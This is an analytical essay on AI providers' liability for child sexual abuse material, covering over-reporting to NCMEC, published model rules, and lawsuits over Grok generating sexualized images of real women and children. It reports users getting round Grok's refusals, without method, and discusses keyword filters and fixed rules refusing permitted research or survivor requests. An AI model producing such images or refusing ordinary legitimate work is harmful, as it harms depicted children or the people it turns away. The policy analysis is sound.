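### Why companies report when in doubt

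C is even smaller for reports. A company that reports an innocent user has legal immunity in nearly every case, so it loses only some staff time and perhaps a customer. Pfefferkorn forecast in 2024 that platforms would report all AI-generated CSAM, whether or not the law required it, and leave NCMEC and the police to work out which images involved a real child.

She expected this partly for practical reasons. Distinguishing a photograph from a realistic generated image takes new tools and more expertise than most content moderators have. A moderator who recognizes a generated image probably can't tell whether it shows an identifiable child or whether the model was trained on real abuse imagery. Publicity also matters, since Meta got bad press in 2022 over a training document that told moderators to assume a person was an adult when unsure of the person's age. Companies were also already reporting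 material they didn't have to. NCMEC's reporting system even had a label for anime and drawings, which the "indistinguishable" part of the federal definition excludes.

People who work at platforms told Grossman and colleagues much the same. In one example, a company finds an explicit image of a woman who could be 17 or 22, and reports it in case she later turns out to have been 17. One employee said that no authority will confirm in advance that a file is legal ("No one blesses you and says you've done what you need to do") and that different juries might disagree about what counts as CSAM.

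The statute doesn't punish honest mistakes about age, but companies still fear liability for them because they can't be sure a prosecutor will believe a mistake was honest. They can avoid the question entirely by filing a report.

Some companies keep reporting material even after NCMEC disagrees that it is CSAM. Grossman and colleagues describe a platform that said it would go on reporting a meme as CSAM after NCMEC told it that NCMEC did not classify the meme that way. The platform didn't consistently mark these reports as memes, so police officers had to spend time closing them one by one.

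The law is not the only reason for bad reports. Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, which summarizes the same study, also blames executives who won't spare engineers to fill in the reporting form properly, high staff turnover and a lack of written guidance. One company had been automatically submitting files that its AI tool had wrongly identified as CSAM. NCMEC had written to the company about it, but so kindly that the staff didn't realize how bad the problem was. This looks more like carelessness than fear of prosecution, although immunity for negligent reports reduces the legal risk of being careless.

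### Report volumes since the forecast

Reports to NCMEC fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 21.3 million in 2025, and the number of attached files fell from about 106 million to 62 million. The drop is weak evidence against the claim that companies are reporting more and more out of caution, because NCMEC now lets companies report copies of a meme in one batch, and a company's reports also fall if it scans less or encrypts its users' messages.

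In 2024, the REPORT Act began requiring companies to report online enticement and child sex trafficking. Reports of enticement rose by 158% in a year, to 1.4 million, and reports of trafficking rose by 323%. NCMEC attributes both increases partly to the new duty, so companies report more when the law requires it. But the increases don't show that companies report too much, and NCMEC considers the new trafficking figures a more realistic picture of the crime than the old ones.

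Pfefferkorn's forecast has held up in part. She was right that companies would leave it to others to identify AI-generated files. NCMEC's staff have identified about 14 times as many as the companies that submitted them did. But there have been fewer AI-generated images than many people feared. In 2025, NCMEC received about 182,000 reports of users possessing, making or trying to make AI-generated CSAM, including many who had uploaded an existing abuse image to alter it. Another 133,000 reports mentioned generative AI without explaining its role. Together these were about 1.5% of the year's reports. In January 2026, Pfefferkorn wrote that reports of AI-generated CSAM were very low in volume, and called this good news.

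Many reports are still of little use to the police. In 2025, more than 10% of the industry's reports didn't contain enough information for NCMEC to tell where the offense had happened. NCMEC named 12 companies whose reports lacked this information more than half the time, including Amazon AI Services and the AI companies Character Technologies, Invoke AI and X.AI.

### Amazon's training-data reports

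Amazon AI Services filed 30,759 reports with NCMEC in 2024, about 84 a day, and more than 2,000 a day in the first half of 2025. The increase came from its deliberately over-inclusive scans of training data. According to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), the company believed it had over-reported to avoid missing something.

NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that Amazon's reports included neither the file nor its hash. It had already told Amazon that it couldn't use the reports, but it didn't learn that many of the matches were false until January 2026, when journalists were preparing to publish the story.

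In April, Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Amazon about the reports. Amazon (2026) replied that people had since reviewed the files. They found that 4,376 of the 1,098,047 reported files were CSAM. The other 99.6% were false positives, and Amazon retracted those reports. The retracted reports made up about one in 20 of all the reports that NCMEC counted for 2025.

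The formula gives a rough idea of how Amazon weighed its mistakes. Amazon filed about 250 false reports for each true one, which makes sense only if missing a real file would hurt the company at least 250 times as much as filing a mistaken report. That seems plausible when a program files the reports and the recipient has to deal with them. No users were attached to these files, so Amazon didn't risk angering a customer either.

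A loose threshold makes sense for cleaning training data. Amazon scanned billions of files, and discarding a million innocent ones would hardly affect a model. The problem was that Amazon used the same threshold to decide what to report to NCMEC, without having anyone look at the files first.

The law alone probably doesn't explain that decision, because Amazon's competitors worked under the same law. Google and OpenAI also scan their training data and have reported what they found. Companies other than Amazon filed only about 12,000 training-data reports in 2025, and NCMEC said the other companies' AI-related reports contained details that police could use. These companies may have scanned less data than Amazon, but they evidently didn't think the law required them to report every doubtful match.

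Amazon then changed its practice, although the law had not changed. Public criticism had raised C in the formula. After the press coverage and the senator's letter, Amazon told the senator that it had added filters to reduce false positives and would include more detail in future reports. NCMEC says it saw significant improvements in the early months of 2026.

### Why a company might prefer not to look

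US companies have to report only the CSAM they know about, so the law that encourages them to report too much of what they find may also discourage them from looking for it. This is a serious problem for the view that liability makes companies too cautious, because a cautious company might decide it is safest to know as little as possible.

Scanning creates a lot of work. Grossman and colleagues heard about a company that switched on PhotoDNA, a widely used hash-matching program. Within 90 minutes, it had flagged so much material, much of it wrongly, that the company's small team would have needed eight months to review it. After reporting the real CSAM, the company may have to answer warrants, and its employees may have to testify in court, sometimes years later. A start-up that hears about this might well decide not to use the program.

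Heavier fines for failing to report could strengthen the temptation not to scan. As long as nobody at the company has seen a file, the company risks almost no penalty, because a prosecutor can't show that it knew about the file. Once an employee confirms a match, the company faces the full penalty for ignoring it. Raising the fine gives companies that scan a stronger reason to report everything, and gives those that don't a stronger reason not to start. One platform employee described both temptations to Grossman and colleagues, saying that without feedback from the police, a company either hands over anything it has or "you bury your head in the sand."

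It is hard to tell how many companies choose not to look for CSAM. More than 2,000 are registered to report to NCMEC, but just over 300 did so in 2025, and five of them sent more than three-quarters of the industry's reports. Some of the companies that filed none presumably had nothing to report. Grossman and colleagues name Telegram as an important platform that wasn't searching for CSAM, and it filed no reports in 2023. But Telegram is based in Dubai, so it's a weak example of how US law affects American companies.

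Many American companies scan anyway. The platform employees in the study said they did so voluntarily, and one called finding and removing CSAM a business need. Grossman and colleagues warn that companies willing to give interviews are probably more conscientious than others. Still, fear of the fine for not reporting can't be why these companies scan, because they could avoid it more cheaply by not scanning, so they must have other motives, such as keeping their users, avoiding scandal or protecting children. The willful-blindness rule and the EU's new ban also limit how far ignorance can protect a company.

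Unlike most older platforms, AI companies can have a model decline a request, or a classifier block it, without any employee reading it. It is unsettled whether a classifier's score alone gives a company actual knowledge. If it does not, a provider that cared only about liability would refuse a wide range of requests and review very few. The researcher would get no help with her transcripts, and an offender who made the same request would be refused without anyone finding out about him. The largest providers don't behave like this. OpenAI reports users who ask for CSAM even when its model has refused them, so something other than US liability must influence it.

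## The case that a fixed line is right whatever the law says

AI companies and child-protection organizations give moral and practical reasons for never producing sexual content about children, and most of these reasons would still hold if Congress repealed every penalty for CSAM. If the reasons are sound, the liability asymmetry hardly matters for that kind of content, because a provider that cared only about children would also refuse to produce it. The reasons are much weaker for requests to discuss, prevent or detect abuse. The researcher with the grooming transcripts, for example, only needs a model to read them.

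### What the written rules make unconditional

OpenAI publishes the most detailed rules of the three companies compared here. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a description of how the company wants its models to behave, sorts problematic content into three categories:

- Sensitive content, such as erotica and gore, is acceptable in a suitable context, such as a medical or historical one.
- Restricted content, such as detailed instructions for making weapons, is off limits in every context, but the model may translate, summarize or classify a text that the user supplies.
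- Prohibited content has no exceptions at all, even for text the user supplies. Sexual content involving minors is the only thing in this category.

The prohibition applies "whether fictional or real," and the model may not justify such content or suggest other ways to find it. No user, business customer or system message from OpenAI can override the rule. In OpenAI's example, the model declines a request for a story about a high-school freshman having sex with a teacher and offers one about the psychological and legal consequences, without sexual detail. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates to the Model Spec in December 2025 and August 2026 but mention no change to this rule.

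The same rule lets the model discuss the subject in "non-graphic educational or sex-ed contexts" and respond to people's non-graphic accounts of their own abuse. OpenAI therefore has a fixed line against producing sexual content about minors but is flexible about discussing abuse.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which bind users, prohibit any use that would "cause, enable, facilitate, support, or encourage" the sexual abuse, exploitation or sexualization of anyone under 18. OpenAI may grant particular partners exceptions to "certain restrictions," but it doesn't list those restrictions. An exception to the usage policies would not by itself change what the model produces, because the Model Spec's rule has no override.

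Anthropic's usage policy also has a fixed line. It prohibits creating or promoting CSAM, facilitating grooming, and "sexualizing minors in any context, including fiction or roleplay," according to Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers*. Anthropic used to word the rule more broadly. In April 2024, it wrote that its policies prohibited content that "describes" child sexual exploitation, and a policy it has since replaced used the same verb. Read literally, that would cover a court judgment or a survivor's memoir. Neither sexualizes a child, so the current wording fits the harm better.

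Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is broader than the others but less absolute. It prohibits content that "relates to child sexual abuse or exploitation," which, read literally, includes a leaflet on the subject for parents. But Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit outweighs the harm, and the policy does not exclude child sexual abuse content from these exceptions. An exception could not make it lawful for Google to generate CSAM, but for written fiction the policy leaves open an exception that OpenAI and Anthropic rule out.

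Anthropic presents its refusals as part of a voluntary commitment. In 2024 it signed Safety by Design for Generative AI, a set of principles for preventing child sexual abuse at every stage from developing a model to maintaining it. Thorn, a nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, leads the initiative with All Tech Is Human, an organization concerned with technology's effects on society. OpenAI says in a statement on the Internet Watch Foundation's website that it has long supported the principles.

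A provider can keep such a commitment by leaving out a capability. Anthropic's *Progress on our Child Safety Commitments* (2025) describes design choices made to prevent misuse and notes that the Claude models of the time did not generate images or videos. Anthropic's current guidance says that Claude does not produce photorealistic images or videos. Users cannot persuade a model to produce images it is unable to make, but people with legitimate uses for the feature also go without it.

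### Harm before anyone shares an image

A website can remove a photograph it hosts after a complaint, but an AI provider can't recall an image once the user has saved it, so its best chance to prevent harm is before the image exists. OpenAI makes this argument in its 2026 policy paper. In a foreword, the attorneys general of North Carolina and Utah call getting prevention right at this early stage the "single highest-leverage investment" the industry can make in child safety. They endorsed several layers of protection, including human oversight, and did not argue that a model should ignore context.

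Making an image can wrong a child even if nobody else ever sees it. Someone who generates a sexual image of a neighbor's daughter has used her likeness in a way she could not consent to, and other people might see the image for as long as the file exists. If the model was trained on photographs of real abuse, generating the image also puts those victims' photographs to a new use. An image of a child who doesn't exist may not use any real child's likeness, and the case against making it then depends on the model's training data and on what the image leads people to do.

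The evidence is much better for some harms than for others. AI-generated CSAM depicts real children, including known victims. TechBriefly's *OpenAI releases child safety blueprint to fight AI enabled abuse* (2026) reports that criminals use fake explicit images of children for financial extortion, and use AI to write convincing grooming messages. OpenAI has seen users upload CSAM and ask for detailed descriptions of it, and others try to get sexual stories about minors. These reports establish that people misuse AI in these ways, but not how many children this harms.

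The available counts don't fill that gap. TechBriefly cites more than 8,000 instances of AI-generated material reported by the Internet Watch Foundation in the first half of 2025, a 14% increase. That is well above the foundation's own count of AI-generated images for all of 2025, so the two figures must measure different things, and neither counts victims. Michelle DeLaune, who runs NCMEC, writes in OpenAI's paper that generative AI is "lowering barriers, increasing scale, and enabling new forms of harm," a judgment that deserves weight but is not a measurement.

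Other harms are suspected but unproven. Generated images might make viewers more likely to abuse a child, for example, but the research was inconclusive when the judges in *Anderegg* looked at it. Some people may also use generated images in place of real ones, which would reduce harm. Researchers can't settle the matter with an experiment, because they can't randomly assign people to view abuse imagery. Comparing people who view it with people who don't is flawed, because those who seek it out may already be more likely to offend.

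If refusing gives up almost nothing of value, a modest chance of serious harm is reason enough for a provider to refuse without waiting for certainty.

### How little legitimate use there is

Whether refusal is right depends heavily on that cost, as the formula in the previous section shows if C and L stand for the losses to everyone, including children, and not just to the provider. For a sexual image of a child, C is close to zero. If C were $1 and L only $10,000, refusing would be right whenever more than about one request in 10,000 would lead to harm. The true share among requests for such images is surely far higher. Legal penalties raise a provider's own L, but they don't change the right decision, because the losses to society already justify refusal.

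A few people have a legitimate use for the prohibited output. Companies that build detection tools need examples to train them on, and safety testers need to know whether a model will produce CSAM. OpenAI complains that the law prevents it from testing its own models for this, even with simulated material. But these are specialized organizations, and they can work with bodies such as NCMEC, which helped to train and evaluate the image classifier that OpenAI released in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Whatever access such organizations should have, they don't need an ordinary chatbot to make exceptions in the middle of a conversation.

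Fiction is a better counterexample. Toni Morrison's novel *The Bluest Eye* depicts a father raping his daughter, and it is clearly a valuable book. OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules exclude some of the help a novelist might want with a comparable book today. She can still write the scene herself and use a model for the rest of the book, so she loses some convenience. An exception for fiction would also attract many people who aren't writing novels, since OpenAI already sees users present requests for sexual content about minors as stories or roleplay. The rule seems justified to me even in cases like hers, but the harm it prevents is less certain for text about invented children than for images of real ones.

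### Claims a model cannot check

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) points out that a model rarely knows a user's full situation, their intent, or what they will do with its answer. If the researcher pastes in a letter from her university's ethics board, the model receives only text that anyone could have written.

A false claim that works for one person will also work for others. OpenAI's Model Spec applies this reasoning to political persuasion. In its example, a man describes himself and asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. The model should give him general arguments, not ones tailored to him, because otherwise anyone could get targeted propaganda by pretending to be the target.

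The same thing would happen to an exception for researchers. Take the earlier example of 1,000 self-described researchers, one of them an offender, and a check that catches 99% of offenders. About 1 in 100,000 of the people it approves would be an offender. If word spreads that claiming to be a researcher unlocks something offenders want, and 500 more offenders make the claim, a third of the people making it are offenders. The same check then lets about five of them through, or roughly 1 in every 200 people it approves. A provider that tested the exception before announcing it would badly underestimate the danger.

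Both arguments have limits. A provider can check things that its model can't, and OpenAI vets the organizations that use its new classifier. Vetting confirms who somebody is but can't rule out bad intentions. Offenders also have no reason to copy an excuse unless it gets them something useful. Nobody needs to pose as a researcher to have a chatbot explain the reporting duties in section 2258A, and an offender would gain nothing from the answer.

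Companies should also be slow to punish users because a model can't verify whether the researcher is genuine or an offender. A mistaken refusal is easy to correct, but a mistaken ban or report to NCMEC may not be. A company can keep a fixed line for what its model produces and still respond to users in stages.

OpenAI has moved some way in this direction. Its *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, published in November 2026, announced measures that interrupt harmful behavior and direct people to help. According to Newsroom America, a user who tries to find abusive material in ChatGPT now sees a warning that explains the consequences. OpenAI removes the conversation and pauses the user's access for 24 hours, but keeps specialist support available. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, account closure or a report to the authorities. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation,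 a charity that works to prevent child sexual abuse, was among those that advised on the design.

### Whether outsiders can check the rule

Fixed rules are easier to audit. If a model may never write sexual content about a minor, an auditor who finds one such passage has found a violation, whatever the rest of the conversation contains. If the rule allows exceptions for good reasons, the auditor has to judge the reason, and two careful auditors may disagree. OpenAI argues that published rules help people tell whether a model's behavior is intended or a mistake, and has released test scenarios based on the Model Spec. The two attorneys general likewise wrote that the strength of a voluntary framework depends on how specific its commitments are and how willing its companies are to answer for them.

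Outsiders can read the rule more easily than they can test it. OpenAI's usage policies prohibit "unsolicited safety testing," so a charity would need permission to test whether the company's models follow the rule. For images, where the harm to real children is clearest, US law also prohibits anyone from deliberately trying to produce a violation. The argument for auditability is therefore strongest for text.

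The ease of auditing a fixed line also doesn't show where the line should be. A rule that made a model refuse every message containing the words "child abuse" would be a bad one, though it would be even easier to audit.

### Producing material and discussing it

The balance of harms is different when the request is for information. Suppose a parent asks how to recognize grooming, and refusing does $100 of expected harm because some parents will miss the signs. Suppose also that giving an offender the same answer does $1,000 of additional harm. Refusing would then be right only if more than about one in 11 people asking were offenders. The true share is almost certainly lower, and school leaflets already list the warning signs.

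The companies' own websites explain the basics of detection. Anthropic's guidance directs developers to hash matching and grooming classifiers, and OpenAI explains how perceptual hashing works and where to get hash lists. If a model refused to explain the same things, an offender could still read them on the company's site.

The table shows how the written rules apply to some typical requests. Anthropic's column is based on the prohibitions in its guidance for developers, which summarizes its policy.

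| Request | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Write a sexual story about a minor | Never | Never | Prohibited, with a possible artistic exception |
| Explain CSAM law or the signs of grooming | Permitted if factual and non-graphic | Not among the named prohibitions | Prohibited if read literally, with a possible educational exception |
| Help a survivor write a non-graphic account | Permitted | Not among the named prohibitions | Possible documentary or artistic exception |
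| Translate a survivor's graphic account | Prohibited | Unclear; depends on whether the text sexualizes the child | Possible documentary exception |
| Mark suspicious messages in grooming transcripts | Probably permitted if the answer repeats no sexual content | Not among the named prohibitions | Possible scientific exception |

The survivor's graphic account is the hardest of these cases. A woman preparing a police statement may have to describe exactly what was done to her, and she may need the statement in another language. The Model Spec normally allows translation because the user already has the text, so a translated copy adds little risk. OpenAI rejects that reasoning for sexual content involving minors. It has some grounds to, since an offender could present abusive writing as his own testimony and the model couldn't tell the difference. But the survivor still needs the translation,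 and she can't easily leave out the explicit details, as a novelist can. She would have to find a human translator and show the account to a stranger.

The researcher is in a better position, because the model produces no sexual content if it answers with message numbers and a reason for each, and OpenAI lists content moderation and annotation among the legitimate reasons to classify sensitive text. The fixed line would apply if she asked the model to translate the explicit messages or invent new ones to train her tool. A police officer with the same transcripts would also need OpenAI's approval, which its usage policies require for law enforcement uses.

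A company's written rules don't guarantee that its model follows them. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and businesses that build on those models add filters. OpenAI suggests that developers consider blocking or refusing CSAM-related keywords. A filter that matches only keywords can't distinguish a request for abusive material from a question about reporting it, so a product that relies on one may turn away people whom OpenAI's rules would allow its model to help.

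## The case that providers face too little liability

xAI's terms of service prohibit sexualizing children, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules do. Yet in the last days of 2025, users of the social network X got xAI's model, Grok, to turn ordinary photographs of women and children into sexualized images and post them publicly. Survivors' lawyers, state attorneys general and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse, think such failures happen because the law is too easy on providers. In their view, a provider keeps the money that a permissive product brings in, and the people in the pictures bear the harm.

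### Who pays for weak safeguards

In the formula C / (C + L), L is what a provider expects to lose by serving an illegal request. These critics think L is far too small. Suppose a sexual image of a real child does $100,000 worth of harm, and she has a 1% chance of making the provider pay for it. L is then $1,000. If $1 million spent on better safeguards would prevent 50 such images, it would spare children $5 million of harm but save the provider only $50,000. A provider that considered only its liability wouldn't spend the money.

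A victim has little chance of recovering damages. She may never learn which tool made the picture, Section 230 may block her claim, and under section 2255 she has to prove that the provider knew about the offense. Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove nonconsensual sexual images within 48 hours of a victim's request, but she has to find the image first. Pfefferkorn told Hendrix (2026) in *The Policy Implications of Grok's 'Mass Digital Undressing Spree'* that victims of faked nude images miss school, drop activities and fear that the pictures will follow them for life.

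CCDH's *Congress Has a Chance to Get Kids’ Online Safety Right* (2026) compares AI with cars, toys and medicines, whose makers can be sued when a negligently made product injures someone. CCDH argues that technology companies rarely take reasonable precautions unless the law requires them. In CCDH's tests, ChatGPT gave harmful responses in 53% of 1,200 conversations with accounts posing as 13-year-olds. These results are evidence of poor safeguards, but they don't show that more liability would improve them.

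The survivors' lawyers make the stronger accusation that xAI knowingly designed and profited from a tool that could sexualize real children, and refused to adopt protections that every other major AI company used (Lieff Cabraser, *AI-generated Child Pornography Deepfake Litigation*, 2026). Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, similarly says that xAI treated the missing safeguards as "a feature, not a bug" and promoted them as "spicy mode" (Silverman, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, 2026). Courts have not yet decided whether either accusation is true.

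### What Grok produced

Elon Musk founded xAI, which now belongs to his rocket company, SpaceX. Its subsidiaries now use the name SpaceX Super Intelligence, but most people involved in the litigation still call the company xAI.

xAI had a warning about Grok Imagine, its image and video generator. In August 2025, when Grok Imagine was a standalone app, a coalition of 15 groups asked authorities to investigate it, according to Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026). Late in 2025, xAI put the editing tools inside X, so a stranger could alter a photograph from someone else's post and publish the result on the same network.

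Reuters journalists watched X for ten minutes and counted 102 attempts to make Grok put people in bikinis. Grok complied with about one in five. According to The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, CCDH estimated that Grok generated roughly three million sexualized images between late December and early January, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children.

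The 23,000 figure is an estimate of sexualized images, a broader category than CSAM. The federal definition requires sexually explicit conduct, and a picture of a child in a bikini often won't meet it. Grok's "apology" for an image of two girls mentioned a possible breach of US law, but it is also poor evidence. A user had prompted Grok to write it, so it wasn't an admission by the company.

The clearest evidence that Grok has generated CSAM comes from xAI itself, which alleged in a July 2026 lawsuit against a user that he had used Grok to generate it.

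### xAI's response

The company first answered questions from Reuters with an automatic reply, "Legacy Media Lies." Musk posted laughing emojis about some of the bikini edits. When someone asked whether Grok had made images of naked children, he wrote that he was aware of "literally zero." As criticism grew, he said people who used Grok to make illegal content would suffer consequences.

xAI also restricted some image features on X to paying users. Popular AI (2026), in *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*, reports Virginia's allegation that people could still produce abusive images after that change. Plaintiffs in a class action go further and allege that xAI profited by charging for the capability, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Doe v XAI Grok CSAM Class Action 2026* (2026).

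By November 2026, the company's tone had changed. A spokesperson told Newsweek that protecting children was "non-negotiable," that the people who made the images had deliberately violated the company's terms and worked around its safeguards, and that the company had acted promptly to tighten those safeguards.

### Investigations and lawsuits

On January 23, 2026, a bipartisan group of 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI (North Carolina Department of Justice, *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition*, 2026). They asked how the company would stop Grok from producing these images, remove the existing ones, act against the users responsible, and let people on X decide whether Grok could edit their pictures. Pennsylvania's attorney general said in a statement, "You shouldn't wait for a car crash to put up guardrails." Abroad, Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok, and prosecutors in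 Paris opened an investigation.

Three plaintiffs brought the main CSAM class action, *Doe 1 v. X.AI*, in a California federal court in March, with claims including one for damages under section 2255. Two more people joined in July, one of whom, Jane Doe 4, alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 images from a photograph of her at age 11. She also alleges that he chose Grok because it was less restrictive than its competitors. If that is true, weak safeguards at one company can attract offenders whom other companies turn away.

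Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* covers a separate proposed class action by women who say Grok depicted them in sexual situations. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* covers another suit, which alleges that xAI uses Grok's abusive output as training data. Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) reports the allegation by St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, that Grok altered photographs of her, including some from her childhood.

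Governments have mostly relied on consumer protection law. Baltimore sued xAI in March for promoting Grok as a safe, general-purpose assistant (Insurance Journal, 2026). Oregon and Virginia followed in November. Both states allege that the company misled people about its safeguards, and Oregon also argues that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice.

The maximum penalty for each willful violation is $25,000 in Oregon and $2,500 in Virginia, so a thousand violations would cost up to $25 million in Oregon and $2.5 million in Virginia. The attorneys general wrote in January that xAI was investing tens of billions of dollars in AI. An order to change the product could therefore matter more to xAI than the penalties.

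| Proceeding against xAI | Latest reported step |
| --- | --- |
| *Doe 1 v. X.AI*, over CSAM | Two plaintiffs joined in July 2026 |
| Class action over sexual images of women | A judge refused in late September 2026 to pause the case or move it to Texas |
| Class action over training data | Plaintiffs sued in August 2026 |
| Ashley St. Clair's suit, New York | She sued in January 2026 |
| Baltimore's suit | The city sued in March 2026 |
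| Claim by Jess Asato, a British member of Parliament, in London | The claim was before the High Court in July 2026 |
| Criminal investigation, Paris | It was open in July 2026, and Musk had declined to cooperate |
| Oregon's and Virginia's suits | Both were unresolved on December 2, 2026 |

None of these steps decides whether xAI is liable for anything Grok generated.

### xAI's suit against a user

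On July 14, 2026, xAI sued Terry Harwood in a federal court in Texas. Police in South Carolina had arrested him in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors. Reuters' *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'* (2026) describes the case as one of the first that an AI company has brought against a user for generating explicit material. xAI alleges that Grok refused Harwood's requests until he got around its safeguards. The company is seeking damages and a permanent ban. Harwood had not publicly responded to the suit when The Next Web reported on it.

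xAI also argues that its terms of service oblige Harwood to cover its costs if his victims sue the company, according to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026). Even if xAI wins, the victims never agreed to those terms, so the contract can't take away their claims against xAI. One man is also unlikely to be able to pay what a large class action might cost. Mike Masnick, who wrote the Techdirt article, has long argued that users should answer for what they do with a tool. He still found the suit hard to square with Musk's promotion of the bikini edits.

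In its complaint, xAI gives its enforcement figures for 2026: 52,222 suspended accounts, 73,604 reports to NCMEC and at least 244 arrests. The figures show that the company detects and reports a great deal of material, but not how often Grok produced that material.

They also don't show how useful the reports were. Jane Doe 4 alleges that xAI reported her stepfather's activity to NCMEC in February but attached only the original, innocent photograph. She says police then asked xAI for the generated images and the internet address that would have helped identify him, and that xAI did not respond. No court has tested this account, but it is consistent with NCMEC's complaint about missing location information in X.AI's 2025 reports.

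### Whether Section 230 covers a model's own output

The best-known protection in Section 230 covers only information that someone else provided, and anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information counts as its provider. A company whose model makes an illegal picture would therefore lose this protection if a court decided that it had helped create the picture.

There is a good argument that Section 230 does not protect an AI provider when its model generates child sexual abuse material. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that a website loses its protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content illegal. A user may upload a lawful photograph of a clothed child, and the model then adds everything that makes the result unlawful. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during the Supreme Court argument in *Gonzalez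 v. Google* (2023) that AI-generated content might fall outside Section 230, but the Court decided the case without interpreting the section.

A provider can reply that its model is a neutral tool, like photo-editing software, and that the user created the picture by choosing both the photograph and the alteration. Courts have protected services that sort or display users' content by algorithm. The comparison works fairly well for a chatbot that summarizes somebody else's web page, but it is much less convincing for a new image, because the user never supplied the sexual content.

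X both generates images and hosts them, which complicates its liability. If one user saves a Grok image and another posts it, X can argue that the post is ordinary user content. Plaintiffs therefore have a better chance of holding X liable for making an image than for leaving it online.

The states have partly avoided this dispute by suing over the company's own statements to consumers about its product. Oregon's claim about inadequate safeguards is more vulnerable, because the company may argue that it is really about users' images.

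Even without Section 230, victims suing under section 2255 would still have to prove knowledge, and a badly designed safeguard isn't proof of that.

### What the AI LEAD Act and the SAFE KIDS Act would change

Two bills in the US Senate would make it easier to hold a provider responsible for carelessness. One of them, the AI LEAD Act, introduced by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and allow suits over defective design and inadequate warnings. A victim could then argue that the provider should have foreseen the harm, without having to prove that it knew about the image of her. The Center for Countering Digital Hate supports the bill, which was before the Senate Judiciary Committee in August 2026.

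As introduced, the *SAFE KIDS Act*, written by U.S. Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff, would prohibit a provider from "knowingly or recklessly" offering a chatbot that helps any user create sexualized depictions of a child. Recklessness means ignoring a serious risk that one is aware of, and is easier to prove than the willful blindness that counts as knowledge under current law. A warning like the one consumer groups gave about Grok Imagine could become important evidence that a provider was aware of the risk.

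The bill would also require providers to assess the risks to children before offering them a chatbot, before each significant update, and every year. The assessment would have to cover effects on access to information, but only those that result from the risks, so providers would not have to measure how much useful information their safeguards block.

Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on January 3, 2027.

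The two bills would affect the researcher with the grooming transcripts differently. The SAFE KIDS Act's ban concerns sexualized depictions, which she isn't asking for. The bill also excludes systems that a university uses only for internal research and doesn't intend for minors. The AI LEAD Act is broader. If an offender made the same request and then groomed a child, the child's family might sue over the model's answer, which would raise the provider's L for requests like hers.

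### What the Internet Watch Foundation's counts can show

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) wants binding laws requiring companies to build AI systems that nobody can use to produce CSAM. It counted 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, about 2.8 times the 2025 rate. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which the IWF recorded age and gender, according to Pandey.

The count covers only still images. *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (IWF, 2026) reports that the IWF found 8,029 images and videos in 2025, 14% more than the year before. TechBriefly's similar figure for the first half of 2025 is probably this full-year total with the wrong date.

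The number of reports grew much faster than the number of items. The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) gives 491 reports containing realistic AI-generated CSAM in 2025, up from 193 in 2024. A single report can lead analysts to one image or to hundreds, so neither count reliably measures how many people are making the material.

Children are reporting more fake sexual images of themselves. Report Remove, a British service that helps children get sexual images of themselves taken down, received 420 reports in the first half of 2026 involving pictures the children believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* cautions that some of these fakes may have been made with ordinary editing software.

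The IWF may also miss some AI-generated images. Its analysts used to recognize many of them by their overly polished look, but the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that this no longer worked in 2025.

The IWF's counts don't show which model made each image, and this is their largest gap as evidence for the argument about liability. An offender may have used a mainstream service like Grok, or an open model, which anyone can download and run privately. The IWF finds material that people have shared or reported, so an image that never leaves its maker's computer is unlikely to be counted. An increase in the counts could come from worse safeguards at large companies, wider use of open models, or more searching by the IWF.

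Heavier liability can change how a company runs its own service, but it can't recall a model from computers that already have a copy. The class action against xAI also names Stability AI, which released the image model Stable Diffusion. SC Media's *Class-action lawsuit against X.ai’s Grok tool expands with new plaintiffs* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs allege Stability AI released the model without adequate safeguards and later weakened stronger ones after users complained. A judgment against Stability AI might make other developers more careful about future releases, but it would do little about the copies of Stable Diffusion already in circulation.

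### Why more liability might only produce more refusals

A provider can reduce its expected liability by making its safeguards more accurate or by refusing more requests. Refusing more requests carries no criminal risk, but improving accuracy requires testing what the model will produce, and US law makes such testing dangerous for CSAM. Pfefferkorn told Hendrix that companies fear the legal risk and that individual employees don't want to go to prison for doing their jobs. She also warned that an image model can produce explicit material nobody asked for, so a company can't rely on blocking explicit requests.

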